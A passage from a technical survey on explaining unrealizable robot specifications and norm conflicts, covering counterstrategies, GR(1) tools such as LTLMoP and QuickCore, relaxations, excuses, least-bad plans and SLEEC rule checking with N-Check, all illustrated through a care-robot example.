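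They then look for a countertrace, a single sequence of events that defeats the robot whatever it does. For the care robot without the promise, "occupied at steps 1 and 2" is a countertrace. Their program follows the counterstrategy and keeps a list of all the situations that the robot's choices so far could have produced. At each step it picks a move that the counterstrategy allows in every situation on the list. If there is no such move, it stops without finding a countertrace. If every situation on the list was also on the list at some earlier step, it stops because it can complete the countertrace by repeating the moves made since then forever. In their experiments the countertraces were always shorter than ten steps.

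The program can miss a countertrace, because it may pick an unlucky move and because the counterstrategy needn't contain every way of winning. An exact search would avoid this, but Könighofer and colleagues rejected it because of an exponential blow-up. Sometimes no countertrace exists, as with the robot that moves before it looks. Under the home's promise, any timetable the resident fixes in advance leaves the bedroom free at step 1 or step 2, and a robot that happened to choose that step would succeed. To be certain of defeating the robot, the resident has to respond to what it does, coming in at step 1 if the robot does and at step 2 otherwise.

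Whether or not there is a countertrace, the user can play a game in which the program supplies the events and the user chooses the robot's moves. The user always loses, and playing is meant to teach them why. They can consult a graph of all possible plays for help.

Könighofer and colleagues also use model-based diagnosis, the field where Reiter and others discovered the duality between conflicts and repairs. Their "diagnoses" are minimal correction sets of the guarantees, computed with realizability as the yes/no test. In their example, a controller decides when each of two philosophers may eat. It must eventually feed each one if hungry (g2 and g3), but nobody may eat if the food is poisoned (g4). The conflicts are {g2, g4} and {g3, g4}, so the repairs are {g4} and {g2, g3}. The smaller repair, dropping g4, lets the philosophers eat poison. A better one changes g2 and g3 so that they don't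 apply while the food is poisoned, but the user has to understand the conflict to think of it. The counterstrategy, which keeps the food poisoned and a philosopher hungry forever, makes the conflict fairly obvious.

When a counterstrategy is still too large, a more compact notation may help. In 2017 Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert introduced the justice violations transition system, which Maoz and Shalom describe as a simpler and more succinct representation of a GR(1) counterstrategy. It is symbolic, meaning that it uses formulas to represent whole sets of states instead of listing each state.

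### Dead ends and endless detours

Raman and Kress-Gazit applied these ideas to robots by building them into LTLMoP (Linear Temporal Logic MissiOn Planning), an open-source toolkit. The user writes rules in a restricted form of English and marks rooms on a map. LTLMoP translates both into GR(1) and produces a controller if one exists.

The surroundings can defeat the robot in two ways. In a deadlock, the robot reaches a state where every move breaks a safety rule. In a livelock, the robot can obey the safety rules forever but never reaches one of its goals. Missing the deadline in n1 is a deadlock, because after step 2 a robot at the dock has no move that meets the norm. Without the deadline, and with the long way round closed, a resident who never left the bedroom would cause a livelock.

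One of their livelocks shows better than the care home how hard it can be to see a problem by reading the rules. A robot starts on the deck of a house and has to visit the porch. It can go through the kitchen, which opens off the deck, or through the bedroom and then the living room. It must not enter the kitchen while it senses a person, or the living room while it senses a fire. The designer assumes that it never senses both at once. The surroundings can still keep the robot from the porch forever, because a person can appear whenever it is on the deck and a fire whenever it is in the bedroom. A reader of the rules could easily miss this, since at least one of the two rooms is open at every step, but the open room is never the one next to the robot. In LTLMoP the user plays this out on a map where forbidden rooms turn black. After going to the bedroom and back, the robot is in the same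 situation as at the start.

In another example, the surroundings can defeat the robot in its first state. A robot that plays hide-and-seek starts by counting. If its sensor then reports that it has found the other player, the rules require it to hide and to keep counting, but another rule forbids doing both. The designer had not written down the assumption that nobody finds another player while still counting. Raman and Kress-Gazit restored a controller by adding this assumption and similar ones for the robot's other roles, without changing any of the robot's rules.

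LTLMoP's first analysis could detect that a goal clashed with the safety rules, but it highlighted every safety rule, including one in the fire example that the radio must stay off. The 2014 paper narrows down which rules are highlighted. If the rules are unsatisfiable, it uses bounded unrolling, as one of the LTLf tools did, and a propositional solver returns a core. On a hospital map, for example, a robot starts in the kitchen and must patrol a room it can reach only through a certain hall. Other rules forbid that hall and require the camera to be on. The core contains the starting place, the ban on the hall and the patrol, but not the camera rule.

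If the number of steps is too small, the solver identifies only the map as the cause of failure, because the robot couldn't reach the room in so few moves even if it could use the hall. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest useful number, so they used 15 steps unless they stated otherwise.

Unrolling doesn't work directly for unrealizable rules, since some sequences of events let the robot succeed. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore take the events from the counterstrategy and give them to the solver as facts. For a deadlock, unrolling one step from the dead end is enough. For a livelock, they need a countertrace, which they unroll over many steps. If no countertrace exists, as with the fire and the person, they use the deletion algorithm instead and run a realizability test for each safety rule.

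The one-step method for deadlocks is quick but can give a misleading result. The care robot reaches its dead end after step 2, while it is still at the dock. At that point the map and n1 are enough to rule out every move, so the solver would return only n1 and omit n2 and n3, the norms that kept the robot at the dock. The deletion algorithm, which tests the whole game each time, would return all three. There is little reason to avoid it on examples as small as those in the paper, since computing a counterstrategy for the fire example took about five milliseconds.

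### QuickCore and Punch

Larger specifications need faster methods, because every realizability test means solving a game. Maoz and Shalom designed QuickCore for GR(1) in particular. It removes rules in an order that makes the later tests cheap:

1. It first tests the specification without any recurring goals. If the robot still has no strategy, QuickCore drops all of these goals, together with the recurring assumptions, which can no longer make a difference. Otherwise it uses delta debugging to find a minimal set of recurring goals.
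2. It then reduces the safety rules, again with delta debugging.
3. It removes the initial conditions one at a time. The winning region doesn't depend on them, so it computes this region once and only checks whether the robot can start inside it.

Maoz and Shalom compared QuickCore with delta debugging applied to all the rules at once. The table gives QuickCore's average running time as a fraction of delta debugging's. The first two groups are the students' Lego robots, and the third consists of artificially enlarged hardware specifications.

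| Time that delta debugging took | Students, 2015 | Students, 2017 | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.1 s | 0.79 | 1.38 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 to 1 s | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1 to 10 s | no cases | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 10 to 100 s | no cases | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| over 100 s | no cases | 0.015 | 0.20 |

On the slowest student specifications, QuickCore was more than sixty times faster. In the median case it ran only 11 to 20 per cent fewer realizability tests, so most of the gain must come from making each test faster.

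Punch, the enumerator from the section on algorithms, can use QuickCore to find each core. Within ten minutes it found every core for 36 of the 40 student specifications, while a simple top-down search finished fewer than half. Punch finished at most 6 of the 30 hardware specifications, and the simple search finished none.

Extra machinery such as the care robot's step counter can make a core wrong. The flag for delivery has to start switched off. If the program minimises only the rules that the designer wrote as guarantees, it can leave out this requirement and return a list of rules that the robot could obey by switching the flag on at the start. Maoz and Shalom avoid this by including such auxiliary rules in the search and reporting them as the engineer wrote them.

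The running example is a lift that serves three floors. It starts on the first floor and must visit every floor again and again, but it may not go up unless somebody has pressed a button. Punch finds six cores of three or four rules each. The ban on going up without a request is the only rule in all six, so it is the only one whose removal alone would solve the problem.

### Events that win whatever the robot replies

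The methods above compute a counterstrategy first and then simplify it. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) search for the simple explanation directly. A shield is a program that overrides any action by a learned controller that would break a safety rule. The rules may involve numbers, so there can be infinitely many possible states. If the rules are unrealizable, no shield can enforce them in every situation, and the designer needs to know why.

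Their "unconditional" explanation is a finite list of events that defeats the shield whatever it replies. For a length of k steps, they write φₜ for the rules at step t, eₜ for the events at that step and rₜ for the reply, and ask a solver whether this formula is true:

∃ e₀, …, eₖ₋₁ ∀ r₀, …, rₖ₋₁ ¬(φ₀ ∧ … ∧ φₖ₋₁)

In their example, the surroundings supply a whole number x at each step and the system responds with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, the current y must be below x. No single value of x defeats the system, but 1 followed by 2 does, because the second y would have to be a whole number strictly between 1 and 2.

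For the care robot without the promise, the same search would return "occupied at steps 1 and 2" once it covered steps 0 to 3. A shorter search would find nothing, because it would stop before the deadline and count any requirement beyond its last step as met.

In a "conditional" explanation, later events can depend on the robot's earlier replies, so the formula alternates several times between "there is" and "for all". The care robot that moves before it looks needs a conditional explanation when the home's promise is in place. Rodríguez and colleagues show that any explanation the search returns is genuine. The search for conditional explanations also finds one whenever the surroundings can win within k steps, so finding none proves only that they can't win within k steps. The method covers only safety rules, because no finite list of events can show that the robot will never reach a recurring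 goal.

### Rules or events

Cores are usually short. In the student specifications, QuickCore's cores typically contained less than a fifth of the guarantees, or about five out of 25. Countertraces were also short in the experiments by Könighofer and colleagues. A full counterstrategy, however, has to cover every reply the robot might make, so it can become much too long to read.

For the lift, the events give a much shorter explanation than the six lists of rules. The whole specification fails if nobody ever presses a button, and this alone accounts for five of the six cores. The sixth core omits the rule about where the lift starts, so somebody has to call the lift down to the first floor before the button presses stop. An engineer who read only the lists would have to work out these events. But the events don't show which rule to relax, while the lists single out the ban on going up without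 a request.

A counterstrategy also shows only one way the robot can fail, and ruling it out may not be enough. Suppose the nurse is told that somebody may enter the bedroom at step 1 and stay, and the home promises that this won't happen. A robot that looks before it moves then has a strategy, but a robot that can't look still has none, and the nurse would need another explanation. For rules, the complete list of conflicts avoids this problem, because a repair that hits every conflict is certain to work.

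Neither answer includes the probability of failure. If the resident visits the bedroom only once a week, the nurse might prefer a robot that sets off despite the small risk of breaking a norm. Realizability doesn't depend on this probability, because it requires the robot to succeed in every course of events that the assumptions allow.

The two answers are easy to combine, as LTLMoP does in another case on the hospital map. A user tells the robot "Follow me" and "Avoid the kitchen", then plays the robot's part in the game. The program moves the person into the kitchen. When the user tries to send the robot in after them, LTLMoP blocks the move and displays the rule about the kitchen. The care robot could give a similar explanation in one sentence: "I can't guarantee n1, n2 and n3 together, because somebody may enter the bedroom at step 1 and still be there at step 2." This is longer than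 the list of norms, but it helps the nurse understand why the room is empty.

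## Saying what would have to give: changes and least bad plans

In the home as first described, the bedroom is occupied all day and only the robot acts, so there are no events to report and the nurse hears only the two lists of norms. Eifler, Frank and Hoffmann argue in *Explaining Soft-Goal Conflicts through Constraint Relaxations* that such lists are incomplete, because a minimal conflict identifies which goals clash but not why. From {n1, n2, n3}, the nurse can tell that the robot can't deliver on time while avoiding both the bedroom and the wet floor, but not whether mopping the floor for ten minutes would help.

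Eifler and colleagues therefore add the smallest change that would end the conflict, such as a deadline one hour later. In *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations*, Gupta, Genc and O'Sullivan (2022) similarly object that interactive constraint programs commonly advise users to drop some of their requirements, and they look for ways to change the requirements instead.

### The smallest change that ends a conflict

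The care robot's conflict over the routes would end if the bedroom were empty, the corridor were dry, or the deadline were moved to step 4, which would leave time for the long way round. None of these small changes would end the conflict over the dock. The table shows which minimal conflicts remain after each change.

| Change | Minimal conflicts that remain |
|---|---|
| None | {n1, n5} and {n1, n2, n3} |
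| Empty bedroom | {n1, n5} |
| Dry corridor | {n1, n5} |
| Deadline of step 4 | {n1, n5} |
| Deadline of step 5 or 6 | {n1, n2, n3, n5} |
| Deadline of step 7 | none |
| Deadline of step 5 and an empty bedroom | none |

With a deadline of step 5, the robot can meet n1 and n5 together by waiting at the dock until step 3 and then taking a short route. But each of the two short routes breaks another norm, so a larger conflict replaces the old one. If only the deadline changes, the robot needs a deadline of step 7 or later to obey all five norms, because it then has time to wait for the nurse and take the long route.

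Eifler describes the same effect for a Mars rover in her thesis. With 8 units of energy, the rover can't both photograph an icy area and collect a rock sample. With 9 units it can, but only if it gives up its X-ray images, the picture of a crater and a soil sample of the ice.

A task T′ is a relaxation of a task T if every plan for T is also a plan for T′. It is minimally relaxed for a conflict C if some plan for T′ achieves all of C and no less relaxed version of T has such a plan. The explanation of C consists of all the minimally relaxed tasks. There can be several because some relaxations are not comparable. In an example by Eifler and colleagues, a rover that may upload data only between times 4 and 6 can't upload two particular samples unless the window opens three units earlier or closes one unit later.

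This definition deals with one conflict at a time, which can mislead the nurse. If only the deadline could change, she would be told that extending it by one step resolves the conflict over the routes and extending it by two resolves the conflict over the dock. If she then chose the larger extension, the deadline would be step 5 and there would still be no compliant plan. The program should test the combined change before anybody relies on it.

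A relaxation may only add possibilities. Allowing the robot to keep the nurse's appointment at either step 3 or step 4 is therefore a relaxation. Moving the appointment from step 3 to step 4 is not, because a robot that is at the dock at step 3 may have left by step 4. If the bedroom is also empty, allowing either step solves the whole problem, because the robot can deliver at step 2 and be back at the dock at step 4.

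### Reusing work between relaxations

The simplest way to compute these explanations is to find the conflicts separately for each relaxed task. The rover's upload window alone has 25 versions, counting the original, and the searches repeat much of the same work. Eifler and colleagues developed two algorithms that avoid some of this repetition. Both start with the original task and move towards more relaxed ones.

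Internal Constraint Reuse (ICR) carries over the goal sets that the robot can achieve. Any set it could achieve under a tight deadline remains achievable under a looser one, so the next search can skip states that lead to nothing better. Search Space Reuse (SSR) also carries over the states. When an action would break the current limit, SSR stores the resulting state and continues from there once the limit is loose enough. However, SSR can discard a state only if it is useless even in the most relaxed task.

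In theory, either algorithm can save an exponential amount of work. Eifler and colleagues describe maps with n keys, which a robot can pick up in any combination. On one map, both algorithms avoid the 2ⁿ combinations that the simple method searches. On another, only ICR avoids them.

They then ran all three methods on tasks with limited resources, such as fuel, and on tasks with time windows. Each task had up to five temporal properties as well as its ordinary goals. The limit for each task was two hours and four gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many tasks each method finished for each relaxation.

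| Kind of task | Limit | Tasks | Simple method | ICR | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | resource | 40 | 18 | 18 | 19 |
| Delivering packages | resource | 50 | 12 | 24 | 9 |
| Planetary rovers | resource | 40 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Buying goods | resource | 30 | 11 | 19 | 9 |
| A parent's afternoon | time | 72 | 35 | 37 | 53 |
| Planetary rovers | time | 138 | 47 | 53 | 96 |
| Satellite images | time | 198 | 123 | 130 | 144 |

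SSR was best on every kind of task with time windows but did worse than the simple method on three of the four kinds with limited resources. Eifler and colleagues attribute this difference to the number of new states. A slightly wider window adds only a few possible start times for an action, whereas more fuel allows additional actions in many different orders. SSR is therefore the natural choice for questions about the care robot's deadline, and ICR is the natural choice for questions about its battery.

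In her thesis, Eifler also tries representing each relaxation by a special soft goal. A program that finds minimal conflicts among goals can then find the relaxations too.

Relaxations are most useful to somebody who can make the change. If a cleaner is free, "dry the corridor" ends the conflict over the routes, and the home doesn't have to give up any norm. But the program is limited to changes that somebody has listed in advance. If the designer listed deadlines and battery levels but not wet floors, the nurse would never learn that drying the corridor would help. Eifler and colleagues leave it to future work to identify the relevant relaxations automatically.

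### Excuses

More than a decade earlier, planning researchers had asked what would have to change for a robot to find a plan. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) considered a household robot that has to tidy a kitchen table but can't get through a locked door to reach it. They define an excuse as a small change to the initial state that would have allowed the robot to find a plan. Here the door would have to start unlocked, so the robot's excuse would be that the door is locked. The change may also add new objects, such as a key.

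Dropping a goal doesn't count as an excuse, and neither does changing any fact that could contribute directly to the goal. Otherwise a robot told to tidy a table could always say it would have succeeded if the table had already been tidy.

An excuse is acceptable if no smaller part of the change would be enough. Suppose the care robot's only norms were n1, n2 and n3. "The bedroom is occupied" and "the floor is wet" would each be an acceptable excuse, but citing both together would not be, since fixing either one is enough.

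A good excuse also identifies the root cause. If a robot can dry floors but has no mop, "there is no mop" is a better excuse than "the floor is wet", because with a mop the robot could dry the floor itself. Causes can also form a circle, as when the robot wants to enter room 1, whose key is locked in room 2, and the key to room 2 is locked in room 1. Göbelbecker and colleagues count every excuse on such a circle as good. A perfect excuse is a good excuse with the lowest cost, based on the costs the designer assigns to possible changes.

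An ordinary planner can find excuses if it is given extra actions that change the initial facts. These actions can appear only at the start of a plan, and their cost is set high enough to always outweigh the cost of the rest of the plan. The lowest-cost plan then begins with the lowest-cost set of changes. If none of the robot's own actions could have made these changes, they are a perfect excuse. Otherwise, the program searches again, this time for an excuse that explains why the robot couldn't make them.

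Finding an excuse is no harder in theory than planning, as long as the number of new objects is reasonably limited. Without a limit, the problem is undecidable for planning tasks described with variables, because the new objects could serve as the memory of an arbitrary computer program.

For their experiments, Göbelbecker and colleagues damaged competition tasks by deleting facts and objects. A fast planner usually found an excuse within seconds, except in a warehouse domain, but it did not guarantee that the excuse had the lowest cost. An exact planner, which did, could be very slow. On one badly damaged logistics task, the fast planner took about a second to find an excuse of cost 5.5, while the exact one took almost half an hour to find one of cost 4.5.

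The ban on changing goals makes sense for an order to tidy a table, but it is too strict for the care home. If all five norms are compulsory goals, even an empty bedroom and a dry corridor together would not let the robot meet them all. A new door leading straight from the dock into R would, since the robot could then deliver at step 1 and be back in time for the nurse. This is a valid excuse, but moving the delivery deadline would be far easier than adding a door. Assigning a high cost to building work wouldn't solve this, because costs only rank the excuses that the method allows.

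### Rewriting the norms

Other researchers keep the building as it is and look for the smallest change to the rules. Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014), in *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, give the example of a robot that has to visit three areas in order and then return to its starting area without crossing the first of the three again. The map shows a clear way back. At high speed, however, the robot follows its path less exactly, so the planner enlarges the forbidden area for safety, which blocks the way back. The user doesn't see this adjustment and learns only that planning has failed.

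Kim and colleagues represent the rules as an automaton whose states are stages of the mission. Each transition between stages is labeled with the facts it requires. A revision deletes as few of these facts as possible, and a fact deleted from one transition stays on the others. If the care robot had to go to R and back without entering a bedroom, a revision could lift the ban on the way there and keep it on the way back, whereas dropping the whole norm would lift it both ways.

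Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete. Kim and colleagues developed a fast approximate method based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It found the smallest revision in most of their tests, but in general there is no fixed limit to how far its answer can be from the best one.

The smallest revision may delete the requirement that matters most. Kim and Fainekos (2014), in *Revision of Specification Automata under Quantitative Preferences*, therefore let users give each requirement a number for how much they value it. They compare minimising the total value of the deleted requirements with minimising the highest value among them.

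The total is hard to minimise because deleting a requirement from a transition adds to it only once, however often the plan uses that transition. How much the next move adds therefore depends on what the robot has already given up, and the path that reaches a state with the lowest total may not be part of the complete plan with the lowest total. Counting a deletion twice doesn't change the maximum, and Kim and Fainekos give an exact polynomial-time method for minimising it.

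Comparing plans only by the most valuable requirement each gives up is fast, but it is a questionable way to choose the best one. It treats giving up ten patient visits worth 2 each as better than giving up a single visit worth 3. A hospital might accept this if the visit worth 3 is an emergency and the others are social calls, but not if the numbers are rough estimates.

Deletion also handles deadlines crudely. The natural automaton for n1 counts steps and accepts the run if the robot reaches R by step 3. Deleting atR from its last transition lets the robot satisfy n1 without ever delivering the medicine. Extending the deadline to step 4 would require adding a state, which this kind of revision doesn't allow. Raman and Kress-Gazit also point out that these methods don't handle reactive specifications, where the robot has to respond to its surroundings.

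In the September preprint *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) revise rules of that reactive kind when an assumption turns out to be false while the system is running, which frees the controller from its guarantees. They weaken the assumption until it fits what happened. If the guarantees are then unrealizable, they weaken those as little as possible.

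Their example is an arbiter that decides which of two devices may use a shared connection (a bus). It has four guarantees. The first two are that each device eventually gets access after asking for it, the third is that nobody gets access while the bus is locked, and the fourth is that the devices never get access at the same time. The assumption is that nobody ever locks the bus, but then somebody does. An earlier repair method deleted both the assumption and the third guarantee. The result is realizable, but the arbiter may now grant access while the bus is locked.

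Georgescu and colleagues suggest two weaker assumptions that would preserve all four guarantees. In the formulas, a means that the bus is unlocked, g1 means that the first device has access, and g2 means that the second device has access.

- G((g1 ∨ g2) → a): the bus is unlocked whenever a device has access.
- G F a: the bus is unlocked again and again.

The first of these assumptions lets the arbiter escape its guarantees. It is logically equivalent to the third guarantee, and the arbiter controls g1 and g2. In a GR(1) game the surroundings move first, so they could lock the bus permanently. The arbiter could then grant access anyway, which would make the assumption false and free the arbiter from all its guarantees. With G F a, only the surroundings can break the assumption, so an arbiter that waits for the bus to open meets all four guarantees. A list of preserved guarantees is therefore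 not enough to judge a repair.

In five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept every original guarantee, and their method did better than one that drops whole formulas. The care home example shows why weakening a norm can be better than dropping it. Suppose the home has promised that the bedroom is never occupied at two consecutive steps, and a resident stays for two steps. Dropping n1 would make n2 and n3 realizable, but so would moving the deadline in n1 to step 4, because the robot could then take the long way round whatever the resident did.

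### The least bad plan

Somebody has to agree to each of these changes. At three in the morning there may be no cleaner to dry the floor and no nurse to extend the deadline, but the robot still has to do something. It can choose the plan that violates its norms least and explain the choice afterwards.

The plans worth considering correspond to the minimal correction sets. A plan is worth considering if no other plan keeps all the norms it keeps and at least one more. The norms such a plan keeps form one of the maximal achievable sets that MARCO looks for, so the norms it breaks form a minimal correction set.

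Conversely, every minimal correction set has a plan that breaks exactly the norms in that set. Some plan meets all the norms outside the set, and it must break every norm inside, because if it met one, a smaller set would have been enough. A plan that meets as many norms as possible therefore breaks exactly the norms in a minimal correction set with the fewest members. For the care robot, this set is {n1}, and the plan is to wait at the dock.

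Weighting the norms can change which plan is chosen. Suppose the home gives n1 to n5 the weights 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and a plan's penalty is the total weight of the norms it breaks.

| Norms broken | Plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| n1 | wait at the dock | 5 |
| n2 and n5 | deliver through the bedroom | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| n3 and n5 | deliver through the corridor | 2 + 1 = 3 |

The robot crosses the wet floor and misses the handover to the nurse. As long as every weight is positive, no plan outside the table can have a lower total weight than all of these, since any other plan breaks every norm in at least one of these sets and at least one other norm. Because of the duality between conflicts and repairs, we can also describe this choice, n3 and n5, as the set of norms with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from each conflict.

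The choice is only as good as the weights. If n3 had a weight above 3, the robot would go through the bedroom, and if n1 had a weight below 3, it would wait. The person who gave n3 a weight of 2 may have been thinking of dirty wheels rather than a heavy robot sliding into a resident.

### Asking a robot why it didn't steal the watch

Kasenberg and colleagues show how a robot can defend such a choice. Their example, ShopWorld, has a robot whose owner sends it to buy a watch. It can pick the watch up, put it down, buy it or leave the store. It has two rules:

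- F(leftStore ∧ holding): leave the store with the watch.
- G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding ∧ ¬bought): never leave with a watch that it hasn't bought.

The rule against stealing has the higher priority. A robot with enough money picks up the watch, buys it and leaves. If the owner hasn't given it enough, it leaves at once with nothing.

The program tracks the rules with automata, as in the section on planning, and searches for the course of action that best satisfies them, given their priorities and weights. The rules must be ones that a finite run can settle, which excludes formulas such as G F atD.

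The owner can ask about any property that the same kind of formula can express. "Why didn't you leave the store with the watch?" becomes "Why G ¬(leftStore ∧ holding)?" The program answers in three steps:

1. It checks that the property is true of what the robot did. If not, the question rests on a mistake, and the program returns evidence of that. Here the property is true, because the robot left with nothing.
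2. It checks whether any possible course of action would have made the property false. If there is none, it answers that this was impossible. Here there is one, because the robot could have walked out with the watch.
3. It adds the opposite of the property as a new rule with a higher priority than all the others, and plans again. The new plan must do what the owner asked about, and it respects the original rules as well as it can under that condition.

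The new plan is to pick up the watch and leave. It satisfies the errand but breaks the rule against stealing, which has the higher priority. This is the robot's justification, and it applies to every plan in which the robot leaves with the watch, because the new plan is the best of them.

The program supports each comparison with minimal evidence, the smallest set of facts at particular steps that proves a rule was broken. For the theft, three facts at step 2 are enough: the robot has left the store, is holding the watch and hasn't bought it. A broken "eventually" rule needs evidence for every step. To prove that the robot never left with the watch, the program shows that the robot wasn't holding it at step 0 or step 1, when the run ended. Someone who knows the rule but didn't see the robot can check the claim from these facts alone.

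The care robot can answer in the same way, with all its norms at equal priority and the weights above. Suppose the nurse asks why it crossed the wet floor. The robot did cross it, and could have avoided doing so. The best plan that keeps n3 goes through the bedroom and breaks n2 and n5, which have a total weight of 4, compared with 3 for the norms the robot actually broke. Both plans miss the handover, so the robot can leave n5 out and reply, "I could have gone through the bedroom, but it was occupied, and staying out of occupied bedrooms matters more." The minimal evidence against the bedroom plan is that at step 1 the robot would have been in the bedroom while it was occupied.

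This kind of answer works best when the robot has already acted and somebody wants to hold it to account. It is less useful as a guide to the future. If somebody had dried the corridor, the robot could have delivered on time at a cost of 1, missing only the handover, but the nurse can't learn this by comparing two plans that both assume a wet floor. If the robot defends its least bad plan this way every night, a fault in the home's routine may look like an unavoidable dilemma.

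### When the answer is "impossible"

In a larger version of ShopWorld, the store sells glasses and a watch, and the robot can afford only one. It buys the glasses. When its owner asks why it didn't leave with everything, it can say that doing so would have broken a more important rule. If asked further, it describes the theft it would have had to commit. But when the owner asks why it didn't buy everything, the robot replies only that this was impossible.

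Kasenberg and colleagues admit in a footnote that their algorithm does not search for what makes something impossible. In the slides for their conference talk, they list explicit causal models as future work, especially for this case.

A minimal conflict would supply part of the missing reason without a causal model. The program can split "buy everything" into two goals, buying the glasses and buying the watch. The robot can achieve either goal but not both, so the two form a minimal conflict. A relaxation can then also show how much more money the robot would have needed.

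If the nurse asked the care robot why it didn't obey all five norms, the algorithm would stop at the second step and return "impossible", the same unhelpful reply that the planner gave at the beginning. But that step already tests whether the robot can meet a given set of formulas, and the deletion algorithm could use this test to find one of the two minimal conflicts. With {n1, n5}, the robot could say, "I can't deliver by step 3 and also be at the dock at step 3, because R is two moves away."

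Each test would be slow with the planner that Kasenberg and colleagues use, because its running time can grow exponentially with the number of rules. They call it impractical for anything but trivial settings in their slides. In a large home, the program would do better to pass an "impossible" question to one of the faster methods for finding conflicts among goals.

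## Norms written by people: exceptions, conflict checks and translation

The care robot's five norms are short, and none of them has an exception. Rules that lawyers, nurses and ethicists write for real machines often have exceptions, deadlines and fallbacks. Researchers in York and Toronto call such rules SLEEC rules, for "social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural", and write them in a small formal language that reads almost like English. Two of their examples are for a robot that helps a patient to dress:

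- when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen
- when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed

Capitalized words name events, which happen at an instant. Lowercase words name measures, which are values the robot can read at any time, such as whether the curtains are open. Every rule starts with a triggering event and requires a response, which can be a ban, as in "not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes".

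A rule can also have a fallback. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a firefighting drone. When the drone starts filming near a person, it must sound an alarm within 2 seconds, "otherwise" fly home. The "otherwise" fallback takes effect only if the deadline passes without the alarm, while an "unless" condition is checked when the rule is triggered.

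### Turning "unless" into a condition

Before checking the rules, a program removes every "unless". It replaces "A unless p then B" with two rules, one requiring A if p is false and one requiring B if p is true. If the exception has no response of its own, only the first remains. The curtain rule becomes:

- when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes

The new form makes it easier to see that the condition applies only at the time of the request. If a patient asks while dressed and starts to undress five minutes later, the robot still has to open the curtains within the half hour. The home would need another rule to prevent this.

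Several exceptions in a row can be ambiguous. Suppose a drone must sound its alarm when it starts filming, unless a person is nearby, in which case it must fly home, unless the temperature is above 35 degrees, in which case it need not do anything. The drone starts filming at 40 degrees with nobody nearby. It has no duty if the temperature exception applies to the whole rule, but it must sound the alarm if that exception applies only when a person is nearby.

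Mirani's *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* describes both readings and chooses the first, but its logical formula follows the second. The paper's example does not show the difference. A nursing-home robot opens a window on request, unless the patient is underdressed, unless the patient is highly distressed, in which case it opens the window. For a patient who is dressed and highly distressed, both readings require the robot to open the window.

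### What N-Check counts as a conflict

Feng and colleagues check SLEEC rules with a method called N-Check. An ordinary satisfiability test would miss conflicts among these rules because each one begins with "when", so a day on which nothing happens satisfies them all. N-Check therefore uses two other definitions.

A rule is in vacuous conflict if no run that meets all the rules triggers it. The curtain rule would be in vacuous conflict with a rule that bans opening the curtains for 40 minutes after any request. N-Check finds such cases by adding the statement that the trigger occurs and its condition holds, then testing whether the rules can still all be met.

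The other definition is of situational conflict. A situation for a rule is everything that has happened up to the moment the rule is triggered, and may include some later values of the measures. The rule is in situational conflict if, in some situation, the robot has not yet broken any rule but every continuation that agrees with those values will break one. A vacuous conflict is the extreme case, where this is true of every situation that triggers the rule.

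Feng and colleagues illustrate this with two rules. One requires the robot to open the curtains within 40 minutes of a call for support. The other, a rather odd rule, bans opening them for 30 minutes after a request. If someone makes a request ten minutes after the call and the curtains are still closed, the ban covers all the remaining time. If the request had come after nine minutes, the robot would have had one minute at the end to open them.

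Rules with a situational conflict can still be realizable. A robot could avoid this dead end by opening the curtains as soon as somebody calls for support, but N-Check still reports the conflict. A designer could remove the conflict by adding a rule that the curtains must be open within five minutes of the call, because the history leading to the dead end would then already break a rule. N-Check has no map of the building, so it would miss both of the care robot's conflicts, which depend on distances.

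### From a proof to highlighted words

N-Check translates the rules into first-order logic over relational objects. Each event becomes a kind of object with a time stamp. The curtain rule then becomes:

∀q: OpenCurtainRequest. ¬underDressed(q.time) → ∃c: OpenCurtain. q.time ≤ c.time ≤ q.time + 30

In words, the curtains are opened within 30 minutes after every request made when the patient is not underdressed. A single inequality expresses the deadline, whereas the LTLf formula for n1 needed a separate alternative for every step.

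If the formulas are unsatisfiable, the solver returns a proof. For the curtain rule and the 40-minute ban, the proof is short:

1. Somebody who is dressed makes a request at minute T.
2. By the curtain rule, the robot opens the curtains at some minute c between T and T + 30.
3. By the ban, the robot doesn't open them at any minute between T and T + 40, which contradicts step 2.

N-Check traces these steps back to the rules and highlights the triggers, conditions, responses and deadlines used in the proof. It uses the same method to explain why a rule is redundant. For example, "when A then B within 10 minutes" makes "when A and P then B within 20 minutes" redundant whether or not P is true, so N-Check leaves P unhighlighted.

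The highlighted parts resemble the syntax-tree cores in the section on temporal rules, but they come from a single proof. Although Feng and colleagues trim this proof, another might use fewer rules, so the result is a core but not necessarily a minimal conflict.

Situational conflicts take more work to find because the program has to identify a situation from which every continuation fails. N-Check uses the fact that every duty and ban covers an unbroken stretch of time. It looks for a moment when a rule is triggered but obligations the robot cannot escape already block the required response. Every conflict it finds this way is real, but it can miss conflicts that depend on obligations that have not yet been triggered.

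The diagnosis contains both the situation and the rules. In one example, a deaf patient falls just as somebody calls for support. One rule requires the robot to keep the patient company, and another forbids this once somebody has called. The nurse needed this combination of rules and events when she looked into the empty bedroom.

N-Check also looks for rules that prevent the robot from doing its job and for gaps that allow unwanted behaviour. If a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, it can't stay with the patient for half an hour.

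### Nine sets of rules

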